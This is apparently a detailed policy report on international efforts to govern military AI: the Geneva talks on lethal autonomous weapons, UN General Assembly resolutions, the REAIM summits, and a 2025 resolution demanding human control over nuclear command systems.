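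What happened to the prohibitions helps explain their disagreement. The final text has the heading that the Movement had asked for, but much less content under it. On 3 September 2026 the chair deleted a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He left the matter for future negotiations. Brazil complained the following week that the final version did not even recognise the existing legal prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The Red Cross committee said that the final text omitted a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, although the ban had had broad support throughout the three years.

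Most states did not get the wording they wanted on "lethal", but they largely got the meaning they wanted. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) already began its description with "a lethal autonomous weapon system". On the last afternoon in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair read an explanation into the record. He said that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing and includes any system with the listed capabilities. The group had considered and rejected proposals to look instead at a weapon's primary function or the purpose for which it was designed. Those proposals would have let a producer exempt a weapon by describing it differently. Colombia and Ireland deliberately mentioned the chair's explanation the following week, probably because a spoken explanation is easier to forget than a printed clause.

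Other provisions were cut in the last two days. On the Thursday Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability, but by Saturday morning they were gone. Brazil had said that "any wholesale deletion or further dilution would be untenable", and Switzerland had warned that further cuts would put the whole package in jeopardy. Both countries joined the consensus despite the cuts. They could have blocked the report, but that would have meant losing three years of work and going to the November conference with nothing to build on. Russia saw no need for new rules and had less to lose if the talks failed, so its threats were easier to believe.

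Delegations that had lost much of what they wanted still valued the result. Before the final session, ICRC (2026) wrote that the draft captured "much of the substance" of the discussions, though it wanted several additions. Afterwards it called the report "a missed opportunity, but it is far from a dead end". Mexico, Cuba and Brazil listed what was missing but said the text was good enough to start negotiating from. They may have meant it, but they also had a tactical reason to say so, because calling the text inadequate would have given their opponents grounds for several more years of discussion.

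### Votes in New York, signatures in Geneva

While the expert group worked on its text, Austria took the subject to the General Assembly. The full Assembly adopted a first resolution in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It adopted a second in 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and a third in 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The First Committee approved a fourth in October 2026 with 163 votes in favour.

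Support has been flat, although these totals may seem to show growth. The committee and the full Assembly vote separately, a few weeks apart, and more delegations turn up for some votes than for others. In the committee alone, the votes in favour were 164 in 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), then 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025, as Stop Killer Robots reported, and 163 in 2026.

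The resolutions asked for more each year. The first requested a report from the secretary-general, the second arranged consultations in New York, the third urged the Weapons Convention's parties to complete their elements, and the fourth called for negotiations. About 160 governments kept supporting the resolutions as the request grew from a report to a treaty process, which is better evidence of a settled majority than any single vote count.

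In den Bosch addressed the 96 states at the New York consultations in May 2025. In remarks published by the Government of the Netherlands as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he stressed that the expert group had a three-year mandate for the first time and should finish early if it could, preferably by the end of 2025, but it did not finish early. The New York meeting could not set a deadline for the Geneva talks or draft its own text, but it showed diplomats who opposed a treaty that the subject could move to another forum.

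In Geneva, the supporters recruited parties through a series of statements. In September 2025, Brazil argued on behalf of 42 states that the chair's text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) called this one of the session's highlights. Two months later, Brazil submitted a joint paper to the Convention's annual meeting. Stop Killer Robots noted that the paper's backers included both states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and states likely to suffer most from them.

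The largest increase in support for negotiations came in March 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, reported that more than 40 states supported them at the start of that month's session and more than 70 at the end, after a group of African states joined. By September, 76 states did, including 70 parties to the Convention.

African governments turned the coalition from a large minority into a majority. In the final session, Brazil spoke for 47 states, in a statement coordinated with Ireland and Norway, and Algeria spoke for the Convention's African parties. Brazil's group alone was well short of the 65 needed for a majority of the Convention's 128 parties. Most of the African parties had submitted no drafts and said little about the wording, but their numbers gave the coalition its strongest argument for the November conference.

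### The review conference of November 2026

A majority has little formal power in a forum that decides by consensus, but under Article 8 of the Convention, a majority of the parties can have a conference convened to consider a new protocol. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. The conference would have to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the Convention, which in practice means by consensus, so the objectors could still veto it.

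The supporters therefore sought a negotiating mandate from the review conference, which met from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Of the seven, only Panama belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International and two other campaigning organisations asked for a one-year mandate to prevent the talks from drifting.

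The parties had set out their starting positions at the preparatory meeting in September. Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and others said that simply renewing the old mandate was unacceptable. Panama wanted to cut the expert group's meetings from ten days a year to no more than five if the group was only going to repeat itself. The proposal made sense for a small mission with a crowded calendar, and it also put mild pressure on those who preferred to keep talking indefinitely.

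Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Israel said it was ready to continue the discussion under whatever mandate the parties agreed. The United States avoided arguing over whether to negotiate and instead said the work would require more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and "almost certainly a multi-year mandate". It also said that exchanges about national practice would help with "the elaboration of an instrument".

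The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on a weaker verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. That report gives the verb as "develop", while an AP report carried by the American station WFTV gives it as "elaborate". The expert group now has until 2028 to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

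"Elaborate" had already appeared in the 2021 mandate, when the parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023, they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The object of the verb has changed every two or three years, from measures to elements and now to the instrument itself. The verb still matters. When the Convention's parties agreed in 2002 to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, they had a binding protocol within a year.

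The result is closest to the American position in September. The mandate's length and verb both match the American speech, though the verb also had a precedent, and France had said it would accept something short of negotiations. The supporters avoided a simple renewal and got a commitment to produce an instrument, which Russia had not offered, but they did not get negotiations, a one-year deadline or a promise that the result would be binding. Their majority probably made a simple renewal too embarrassing to insist on, but it could not force through a commitment to binding rules, because the United States and Russia both opposed one and either could block it.

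Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The Red Cross committee regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and urged states to find another way to act on the call by 163 governments. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as watered down. The campaign was just as scornful of the previous mandate in 2023, saying that it merely allowed the group to continue gathering ideas, but that mandate produced an agreed text. The new mandate could also achieve more than it seems likely to now, but the same states can weaken the next draft on the last night of talks in 2028.

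Nakamitsu said that a second dispute at the conference, over procedure, had kept the parties from reviewing how states were implementing the Convention's existing protocols, at a time when conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing. Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the week's obstruction. For countries that still have to clear mines and unexploded shells, the lack of a review may have been the more immediate loss. The conference takes place only every five years, and it did not complete the part of its agenda that dealt with those weapons.

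### Divisions among the non-aligned

India and Pakistan have been on opposite sides from the start. Pakistan has wanted a binding treaty since 2013 and submitted a proposal for one in 2023. India is richer and can spend far more on autonomous weapons, so a treaty that limited both countries would suit Pakistan, although Pakistan may also object to the weapons on principle. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In September 2026 it asked for more time to deliberate, opposed stigmatising the technology and warned against "parallel mandates" outside the Convention.

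India has softened a little. It did not vote against the second, third or fourth resolution, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the second. Mali and Niger, which had joined India in opposing the first in committee, also stopped voting against the resolutions. But in September 2026 Lex International, a foundation that funds campaigns for such treaties, still named India with the United States, Russia and Israel among the "key opponents of negotiations", as AFP reported. The United States and Russia can point to India when anyone claims that only the old military powers are blocking negotiations.

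Egypt has supported a ban since 2014, but it has signed the Weapons Convention without ratifying it. It can speak in the Expert group, but it isn't one of the 70 parties that support negotiations, and it could not stop the group from weakening a clause. Iran is outside the Convention altogether. It makes and exports attack drones, and it abstained on the first resolution. Both countries belong to the Movement, which demands binding rules, but its joint position is formally that of the members who are parties to the Convention, so it does not formally commit Iran.

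Brazil, an observer in the Non-Aligned Movement, has done more than any member to organise the majority in Geneva. Lex International credited the effort to Brazil, Ireland and Norway, none of which is a member. The Movement's members supplied most of the votes, and three of them, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Panama, did some of the drafting.

The supporters of a treaty also disagree about what to do if the Geneva talks fail. The landmine and cluster munition bans came from states that took their negotiations outside the Weapons Convention, and some campaigners have wanted for years to do the same with any willing states. South Africa, whose diplomat chaired the landmine talks in Oslo, now opposes this. It wants a negotiating mandate, but told the September meeting that moving the subject elsewhere would deepen divisions. Singapore, also non-aligned, went further, saying that a treaty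 without the main producers of these weapons would "hardly be considered effective" and that it preferred more technical work first. This caution may reflect a sound judgment about drones, which armies value more than they valued mines. It also reassures the treaty's opponents, because supporters who rule out leaving Geneva have little to bargain with.

### What armies do

There is little sign so far that any army has changed its conduct because of the talks. The elements are not binding, and the producers have said they expect to change little. Türkiye, whose companies export armed drones widely, joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new legal duties and did not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines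 to international law, according to the Reuters report *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* in The Straits Times. The best-known national guideline, the American directive, is older than the talks.

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that the Red Cross committee believed autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield, but that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. Armies may be holding back because so many governments and campaigners find such attacks abhorrent. They may equally be waiting for the technology to become reliable, or already be making attacks that no one has been able to confirm.

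A case from Libya shows how hard it is to confirm that a weapon acted autonomously. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it classed as autonomous weapons, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not establish whether the drones were choosing their own targets at the time or an operator was steering them, and the two would have looked much the same from the ground.

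In 2026, the most public refusal to help build fully autonomous weapons came from Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company was enforcing its own terms of use, not anything agreed at the Geneva talks.

Better evidence could come from an idea shared by the United States and India, which are both sceptical of a treaty. In September each asked for the Expert group to become a place where states describe what they do at home. India's request concerned applying the agreed elements, and the United States' concerned carrying out existing legal duties. Taking part would be voluntary, so armies would choose what to disclose, and the exchanges could take up days that other states want for drafting. But a delegate from a country that buys drones, or has them flying overhead, could at least ask the producer, in front of the whole group, who approves a strike and what the operator sees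 before it happens.

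## Are summits or the United Nations setting the rules for other military AI?

The Geneva talks cover only weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Maven, the targeting system that the US military used in Iran, proposes targets for officers to approve, so it falls outside those talks. So does software that plans supply routes, sorts intercepted messages or advises a general on the next move. No forum yet has a mandate to write binding rules for these systems. Since 2023 governments have addressed them at invitation-only summits and through votes in the UN General Assembly.

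The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits and also sponsor the UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) calls the Assembly's process "more formal and inclusive", at least for states. The summits have so far gone into more detail about what armies should do.

### Texts that governments sign up to

The United States announced a first version of its Political Declaration at the summit in The Hague in February 2023 and published a revised one that November. American officials wrote the text and then asked other governments to endorse it. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to carry out legal reviews, train the people who use military AI, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Liberia, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore, all non-aligned, were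 among the first to endorse it. More than 50 governments had done so by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Each has ended with a text that governments can choose to endorse. HCSS, the Dutch think tank that runs the secretariat of the summits' expert commission, gives the number of governments that endorsed the first two texts. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported the number for the third as that summit closed, and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, gives a later count.

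| Summit | Text | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 40 three weeks later | No | No |

The Seoul text, REAIM (2024), is the most likely to show the influence of poorer countries, because South Korea drafted it after consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online. Three of its 20 paragraphs deal with differences between countries. They call for open discussion, since states are at different stages of adopting military AI, and for training and other help so that developing countries can participate fully. Another paragraph calls for controls to keep military AI away from "irresponsible actors", but adds that these should not undermine fair access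 to AI for civilian purposes, which is very close to what the Non-Aligned Movement asks for.

These paragraphs promise cooperation without naming an amount, a date or a donor. South Korea may also have included them on its own initiative, to attract endorsements. Still, the text includes developing countries' concerns, which is more than most of those countries achieved in the American declaration.

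The United States also influenced the Blueprint. The first version of its declaration had a line about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but American officials cut it from the second. The line appears almost word for word in the Seoul Blueprint, followed by a reminder that the ultimate goal is a world free of nuclear weapons.

Kenya has been the most active African government on military AI at the summits and the United Nations. It co-hosted the Seoul summit, hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025, and co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions. It will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026). Kenya will be the first host from the Global South, according to The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*,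 though this is true only if South Korea is not counted as part of the Global South.

Clauses that Kenya wrote are harder to find. Until now it has mainly hosted meetings, put its name to other governments' drafts, and provided access to its neighbours. As host of the Nairobi summit, it will have a large say over the programme and probably over the first draft of any text. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wants the summit to cover standards for how governments deal with private technology companies, as well as practical safeguards. Most African armies will buy their AI from abroad, so this would be more useful to them than another list of principles. TechCabal's *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* (2026) argues for an African host on the wider grounds that the continent had more than 40% of the world's armed conflicts in 2025 but has little part in developing the technology.

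### The 2025 consultations

Before the A Coruña summit, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised a second round of regional consultations, and UNIDIR ran the discussions. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises all five meetings. The first, for Asia and the Pacific, took place in Seoul in May 2025. Meetings followed in Geneva for Europe and North America, in Islamabad for West Asia and the Middle East, and in Nairobi for Africa. The last, for Latin America and the Caribbean, took place in New York and online in December.

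At each meeting, officials described what their countries were doing at home, what they thought the earlier summits had achieved and what they wanted from the next one. They also worked through a fictional scenario in which they chose what assurances to demand when buying an AI system, then responded when something went wrong. The Latin American meeting covered police work, border security and organised crime as well as the armed forces, because of the region's particular security problems. It ended on 9 December, which left eight weeks to get anything it produced into the summit text.

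Afina reports several requests that recurred across the regions:

- Participants wanted practical tools and guidance for applying the principles they already had.
- They wanted regular, organised contact with the companies that build military AI.
- They stressed the gaps between countries in expertise, data and infrastructure.
- They wanted REAIM to have a clear strategy and not to compete with the United Nations.

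Many states also said they preferred the UN for discussions between governments. This is believable because it was awkward for UNIDIR to report. The organisers of the meetings also run the summits, and two of them, South Korea and Spain, paid for the study.

The A Coruña text took up the first request. It makes putting the principles into practice a priority, according to UNIDIR (2026). RSIS found five paragraphs in the text on national policies to keep humans responsible for military AI from design to use.

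The summit text did much less about the gaps between countries. The REAIM commission, which the 2023 summit set up to advise governments, had recommended a central network of experts to spread knowledge and build skills, and a permanent forum for dialogue. RSIS notes that the text includes neither, probably because governments did not want to pay for new institutions. The text also leaves out the commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Of the three, the network of experts might have been the most valuable to a ministry with only one person working on AI.

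The request about companies led to a separate framework of voluntary guidelines for firms that make military AI, which UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched at the summit. The guidelines could help a defence ministry decide what to ask a supplier. But a ministry that uses them as a checklist should know that UNIDIR wrote them with help from Microsoft and others. Microsoft is itself a seller, and it helps fund UNIDIR's technology programme.

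### Why so few governments endorsed the A Coruña text

Support fell by much more than the loss of the United States. If 63 governments endorsed the Seoul text and only 40 had endorsed its successor by late February, at least 22 besides the United States must have dropped out. Some may just have been slow, but only five more signed in the three weeks after the summit. About 85 governments attended, so the non-endorsers were present and chose not to sign. About 30 governments, including China, had also attended the Seoul summit without endorsing its text.

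RSIS blames momentum lost because the organisers postponed the summit from 2025, and worse relations among the governments that might have led. The United States was at odds with China, and with Europe over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* gives a different reason in its title, the fear that a government that restrains its army may help an enemy that does not. This fear probably explains some of the refusals, but the text was not binding, and much of it asks armies to do what they say they already do, such as keeping humans responsible.

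Another possible reason states held back in A Coruña, according to some observers, is that the General Assembly had taken up the subject. RSIS calls this explanation misleading, since the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the Assembly's resolutions to bring the summits' ideas to more states. That fairly describes the sponsors' intentions, but a government that prefers the UN, as many told UNIDIR they did, may vote for the resolution there and feel it has done enough.

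Support is also easier to give in one forum than in the other. In December 2025, two months before A Coruña, 167 states voted for the resolution on military AI. A delegate in New York can vote on dozens of texts in a day, often by repeating what the country did the year before. Before a state endorses a summit text, someone usually has to ask the defence ministry whether it accepts a document about its own conduct, and a government that never asks looks the same as one that refuses. The content differed too, since the resolution invited states to a three-day meeting while the summit text contained recommendations for their armies. The 40 endorsements may therefore be a better guide than the 167 votes to how many governments are ready to accept even mild limits.

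### The General Assembly takes it up

The first resolution, 79/239, came directly from the summits. The Netherlands and South Korea submitted the draft in October 2024, five weeks after the Seoul summit. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) lists the United States among the sponsors, along with Brazil, Chile, Kenya, the Philippines and Singapore.

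Like the Blueprint, the resolution addressed the gap between rich and poor countries and called on states to voluntarily share knowledge with developing countries. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement, abstained.

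The resolution asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views, and 31 states replied. Bruun and colleagues list eleven priorities for future talks that his June 2025 report drew from the replies. The priorities include AI that directly supports combat, rules for military data, help for countries with less technology, and national laws to make companies comply with international law. The report also records a complaint that declarations and summits outside the UN could fragment the work and undermine more inclusive efforts. Guterres recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

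The Assembly agreed to less than he had asked for. Its second resolution, 80/58, arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. UN officials were to write a factual summary, but states would not negotiate anything. Every state could take part fully, as could companies, researchers and campaigners. The summits had brought together the same mix of participants, but by invitation. The resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel and the United States joined North Korea and Russia in voting against it, although the United States had sponsored the first resolution a year earlier.

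Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation warned the resolution could be a first step on an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance of AI. Bjertén and Varella (2025) add in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* that the delegation objected to central control over both the technology and "warfighters". The delegation also argued that a UN attempt to settle how AI develops would grossly violate states' sovereignty and hold back innovation.

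The United States objected this strongly to a three-day meeting with no power to decide anything because of where the meeting might lead, and it had some reason to worry. The resolutions on autonomous weapons also began by asking for a report, and three years later the First Committee was calling for negotiations. A government that wants no binding rules has the best chance of stopping them early in the process, though in this case the resolution passed anyway and the United States lost its influence over the wording.

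### Three days in Geneva

The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under the UN. Much of the discussion was about speed. Participants worried that when software proposes targets quickly, officers have less time to think, so errors kill more civilians and crises escalate sooner. The United States' use of Maven in Iran that spring gave them a recent example.

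In a session on next steps, suggestions ranged from a treaty banning AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants did not agree on any option, although most thought further talks would be useful.

So far no army has had to change anything because of the exchange, but it did help to separate two subjects that diplomats often treat as one. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague who took part, welcomed the attention to systems that advise commanders, which raise different problems from weapons that attack on their own (Asser Institute, 2026). When a weapon is autonomous, a government can at least ask whether a person approved the strike. A person usually does approve strikes recommended by an advisory system, so the harder question is whether that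 person had the time and information to disagree.

Arguello, a speaker at the exchange, also warns in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* that an army that buys military AI can become dependent on its supplier. The brief recommends settling some matters before signing a contract, including whether the buyer can audit the system, how the two sides will communicate about incidents, and how to take the system out of service securely.

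Less-resourced states could act on this advice without waiting for a vote. A defence ministry can put audit rights into a contract next month, which would change what at least one army does. A small buyer may have to take the supplier's standard terms, but suppliers would find it harder to refuse several African governments asking for the same clauses. This is one reason Thigo's plan to discuss such standards in Nairobi could matter more than another declaration.

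### What happened in New York in the autumn of 2026

By October the First Committee faced the question of whether to turn a single meeting into a lasting process. An analysis in Just Security, an American online law journal, had argued in July that the meeting could lead to one permanent UN forum on military AI and related issues. That would help small delegations, which now have to follow several forums.

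PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control in the October debate. Pakistan said armies were already using AI to identify targets. The United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain".

By early November, the committee had approved a Dutch and South Korean resolution for the third year in a row. The Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) links it to a "structured dialogue". The term suggests more regular talks, well short of a mandate to negotiate. Each resolution has therefore led to a slightly more substantial discussion than the one before.

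In the same weeks, UNIDIR opened a new forum on military AI within a research centre it had set up that summer. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), all five permanent members of the Security Council have given money to the centre, including the United States and Russia. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. It makes sense that both countries fund the centre while voting against the resolutions, because a research institute can publish advice and bring people together but cannot start a negotiation. The centre may still be useful to a small foreign ministry, since Geiss also plans work on how armed groups use AI, a concern raised in the regional consultations.

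### The line between civilian and military AI

The UN has designed a better system of representation for civilian AI than exists for military AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks that set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. The panel's members come from every region, and Bruun and colleagues note that one of its two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The Dialogue is open to every government. No military AI process guarantees comparable representation. The REAIM commission is the nearest equivalent to the panel, but it grew out of a summit series, and the UN General Assembly did not appoint its members.

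Both bodies grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a set of 2024 UN commitments on technology and development that was already limited to civilian uses. The Assembly's two general resolutions on AI from that year, one led by the United States and one by China, have the same limit. Excluding military uses helped both resolutions pass without a vote. It very likely did the same for the panel, because states with advanced weapons had little reason to let an international body of scientists assess those weapons.

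The limit suits armed states, but there are better reasons for it. The First Committee and the Weapons Convention already deal with weapons, and a third body could repeat their work or contradict it. Scientists also need evidence they can check, and armies keep most of their evidence secret. Developing countries wanted the Dialogue to help them get AI for clinics, farms and schools, and an argument about Russian drones or American targeting could easily have taken over the agenda.

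Separating military AI from other AI is difficult because the same technology can serve both purposes. Claude, which companies use to write software, reportedly also ran inside Maven. A vision system that can find a person in a crowd can serve a police force or an army, as TechCabal points out. In *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), who all work for organisations that defend free expression or privacy, object to treating military AI as a special case. They use the June exchange as their example. The Latin American governments had already ignored the distinction at their own consultation by discussing soldiers and police together.

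This division is harder on less-resourced states than on others. A ministry with one AI specialist has to choose between the civilian Dialogue and the military talks, and the Dialogue offers something the country's citizens might use.

The panel's work could still be useful in discussions of military AI. If it reports that a type of model often misreads satellite images of flooded villages, a delegate in the First Committee can quote the finding and ask whether armies use similar models to look for convoys, without any change to the panel's mandate. But the panel cannot find out how often officers reject the targets a machine proposes, or how long they spend on each, because only the armies have those records. The UN has not yet asked for them.

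## Can states without nuclear weapons limit AI in nuclear command?

Only nine governments run nuclear command systems, and none has to tell outsiders what software it uses in them. The other 184 UN members cannot withhold components or inspect control rooms, but they can vote in the General Assembly. On 1 December 2025, 118 of them passed resolution 80/23, which demands that humans stay in control of nuclear command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained, although most had already promised something similar.

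### Where AI could enter

Satellites and radars watch for missile launches. Analysts judge whether the signals amount to an attack, planners prepare possible responses, and a communications network carries the leader's order to the crews. AI could help at each step, for example by picking out a missile's heat from background noise, comparing reports from many sensors, drawing up a list of targets, or rerouting an order around a damaged link. In March 2026, the commander of American nuclear forces said that AI was "now integral" to the command's work of interpreting large streams of data (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). It is unclear from the statement whether any of that AI helps judge if an attack is under way.

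RSIS points out that developers have very little data to train or test such systems on. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so a program that does well in simulations may still fail in a crisis. An adversary could also corrupt the training data, and officers under pressure may trust a machine's advice too much.

A false alarm in 1983 shows why the early steps matter. Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. His job was to tell his superiors what the sensors had found, and he had no authority to launch anything. If software had done that job and got it wrong, Soviet leaders would still have made the final decision, but based on a false report.

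Countries outside the conflict would also suffer from such a mistake. Fallout crosses borders, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests on other continents. Other governments tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan and Kiribati, two of the resolution's lead sponsors.

### What the resolution asks for

Mexico introduced the text and led the effort with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. None of the six belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, although the Movement had raised the same concern. Klare calls the text the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of AI in nuclear command.

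The resolution, UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including any that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice. The policies should also rule out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. States may tell relevant forums what they have done, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".
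3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the autumn of 2026.

None of this forbids AI in nuclear command, and the first paragraph implies that some systems will contain it. The second paragraph uses the term "nuclear-weapon States", which in the Non-Proliferation Treaty means only China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. The resolution does not specify whether the term also covers India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The demand in the first paragraph names no states, so it applies to all nine.

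Mexico had started consultations in July 2025. It assured the First Committee that the text would cost nothing and create no new process. RSIS nevertheless describes the result as a platform for continuing dialogue, which overstates what an agenda item provides. Even the agenda item, in the fourth paragraph, met resistance when the Assembly voted on that paragraph separately. It passed by 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

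The consultations weakened the draft. *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-generated record from UN Transcripts, shows Egypt complaining that Mexico had given up much of its ambition in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which still did not support the draft. Switzerland praised Mexico for the same changes, saying they made the text more focused and balanced, and voted for it. The concessions thus seem to have helped with states in the middle, though they failed with the nuclear-armed ones. Egypt and Zimbabwe, both supporters, also found the title too mild, saying that the risks were real and not merely "possible".

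### The reasons for voting no

Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Before the committee voted, Russia's delegate argued that AI in nuclear command belongs in wider talks on strategic stability, which nuclear-armed states should mainly hold among themselves (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegate also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means.

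The point about definitions is sound, and Switzerland made a related one while voting yes, saying the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons. But Russia makes similar promises in equally vague terms. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that Russia told the UN in 2024 that international agreements should avoid phrases such as "forms and degree of human involvement". Russia's national report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference then said that "human involvement and judgment" play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Russia can decide what its own report means, whereas other governments could argue about the meaning of a UN text. As for leaving the subject to the nuclear powers, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major ones in July 2026 on how to put human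 control into practice.

France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States. RSIS reports that the three could not support the text because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. They were right that it leaves these out, since the preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. AI might also help an analyst recognise a false alarm, which would make everyone safer. But an analyst can use such a tool and remain in control of it, so the text could acknowledge these benefits and still demand human control. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about AI's advantages, but both voted yes. The omission could justify an abstention, but it is a weak reason to vote no.

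The three governments could have made a better objection, which is that the Assembly's demand covers command systems as a whole. Read literally, it could include software that routes routine messages. In 2022 the three promised human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "critical", which is missing from the Assembly's demand, lets them decide which tasks matter. RSIS suspects that they mainly wanted to prevent the Assembly from creating expectations about their conduct. That motive fits the separate vote on a harmless agenda item better than a concern about lost benefits does.

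China's reasons were similar to the Western ones, according to RSIS. They are no more convincing, particularly since the preamble quotes China's own promise with approval. The request to publish policies may have mattered more to China. At the same committee session, it said of a different resolution that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and depend on each country's conditions. Resolution 80/23 only urges publication, but China may not have wanted even that on record.

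Pakistan made the most substantial criticism, that the resolution covered only command systems and missed other ways AI could affect nuclear weapons. Kimball describes one of these, in which a military uses AI to track another country's missile launchers and submarines. That country might then fear losing them in a surprise attack and fire early in a crisis. Pakistan has good reason to worry about this, because India can afford much better surveillance. Even a perfectly kept promise of human control over nuclear launch would not reduce the danger, because a frightened human could decide to fire.

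Still, this argument supports a second resolution more than it justifies withholding support from the first. A text that also covered surveillance by conventional forces would have met even more opposition. Pakistan also said that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose. The resolution's second paragraph already allows for most of those differences, since it makes reporting voluntary and subject to national security.

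### Allies and non-aligned states

Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained. It praised Mexico's efforts but wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia, which relies on the same protection, voted yes, saying the text sent "an important demand signal" about human control. Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, was a lead sponsor of the text, which Russia urged everyone to reject.

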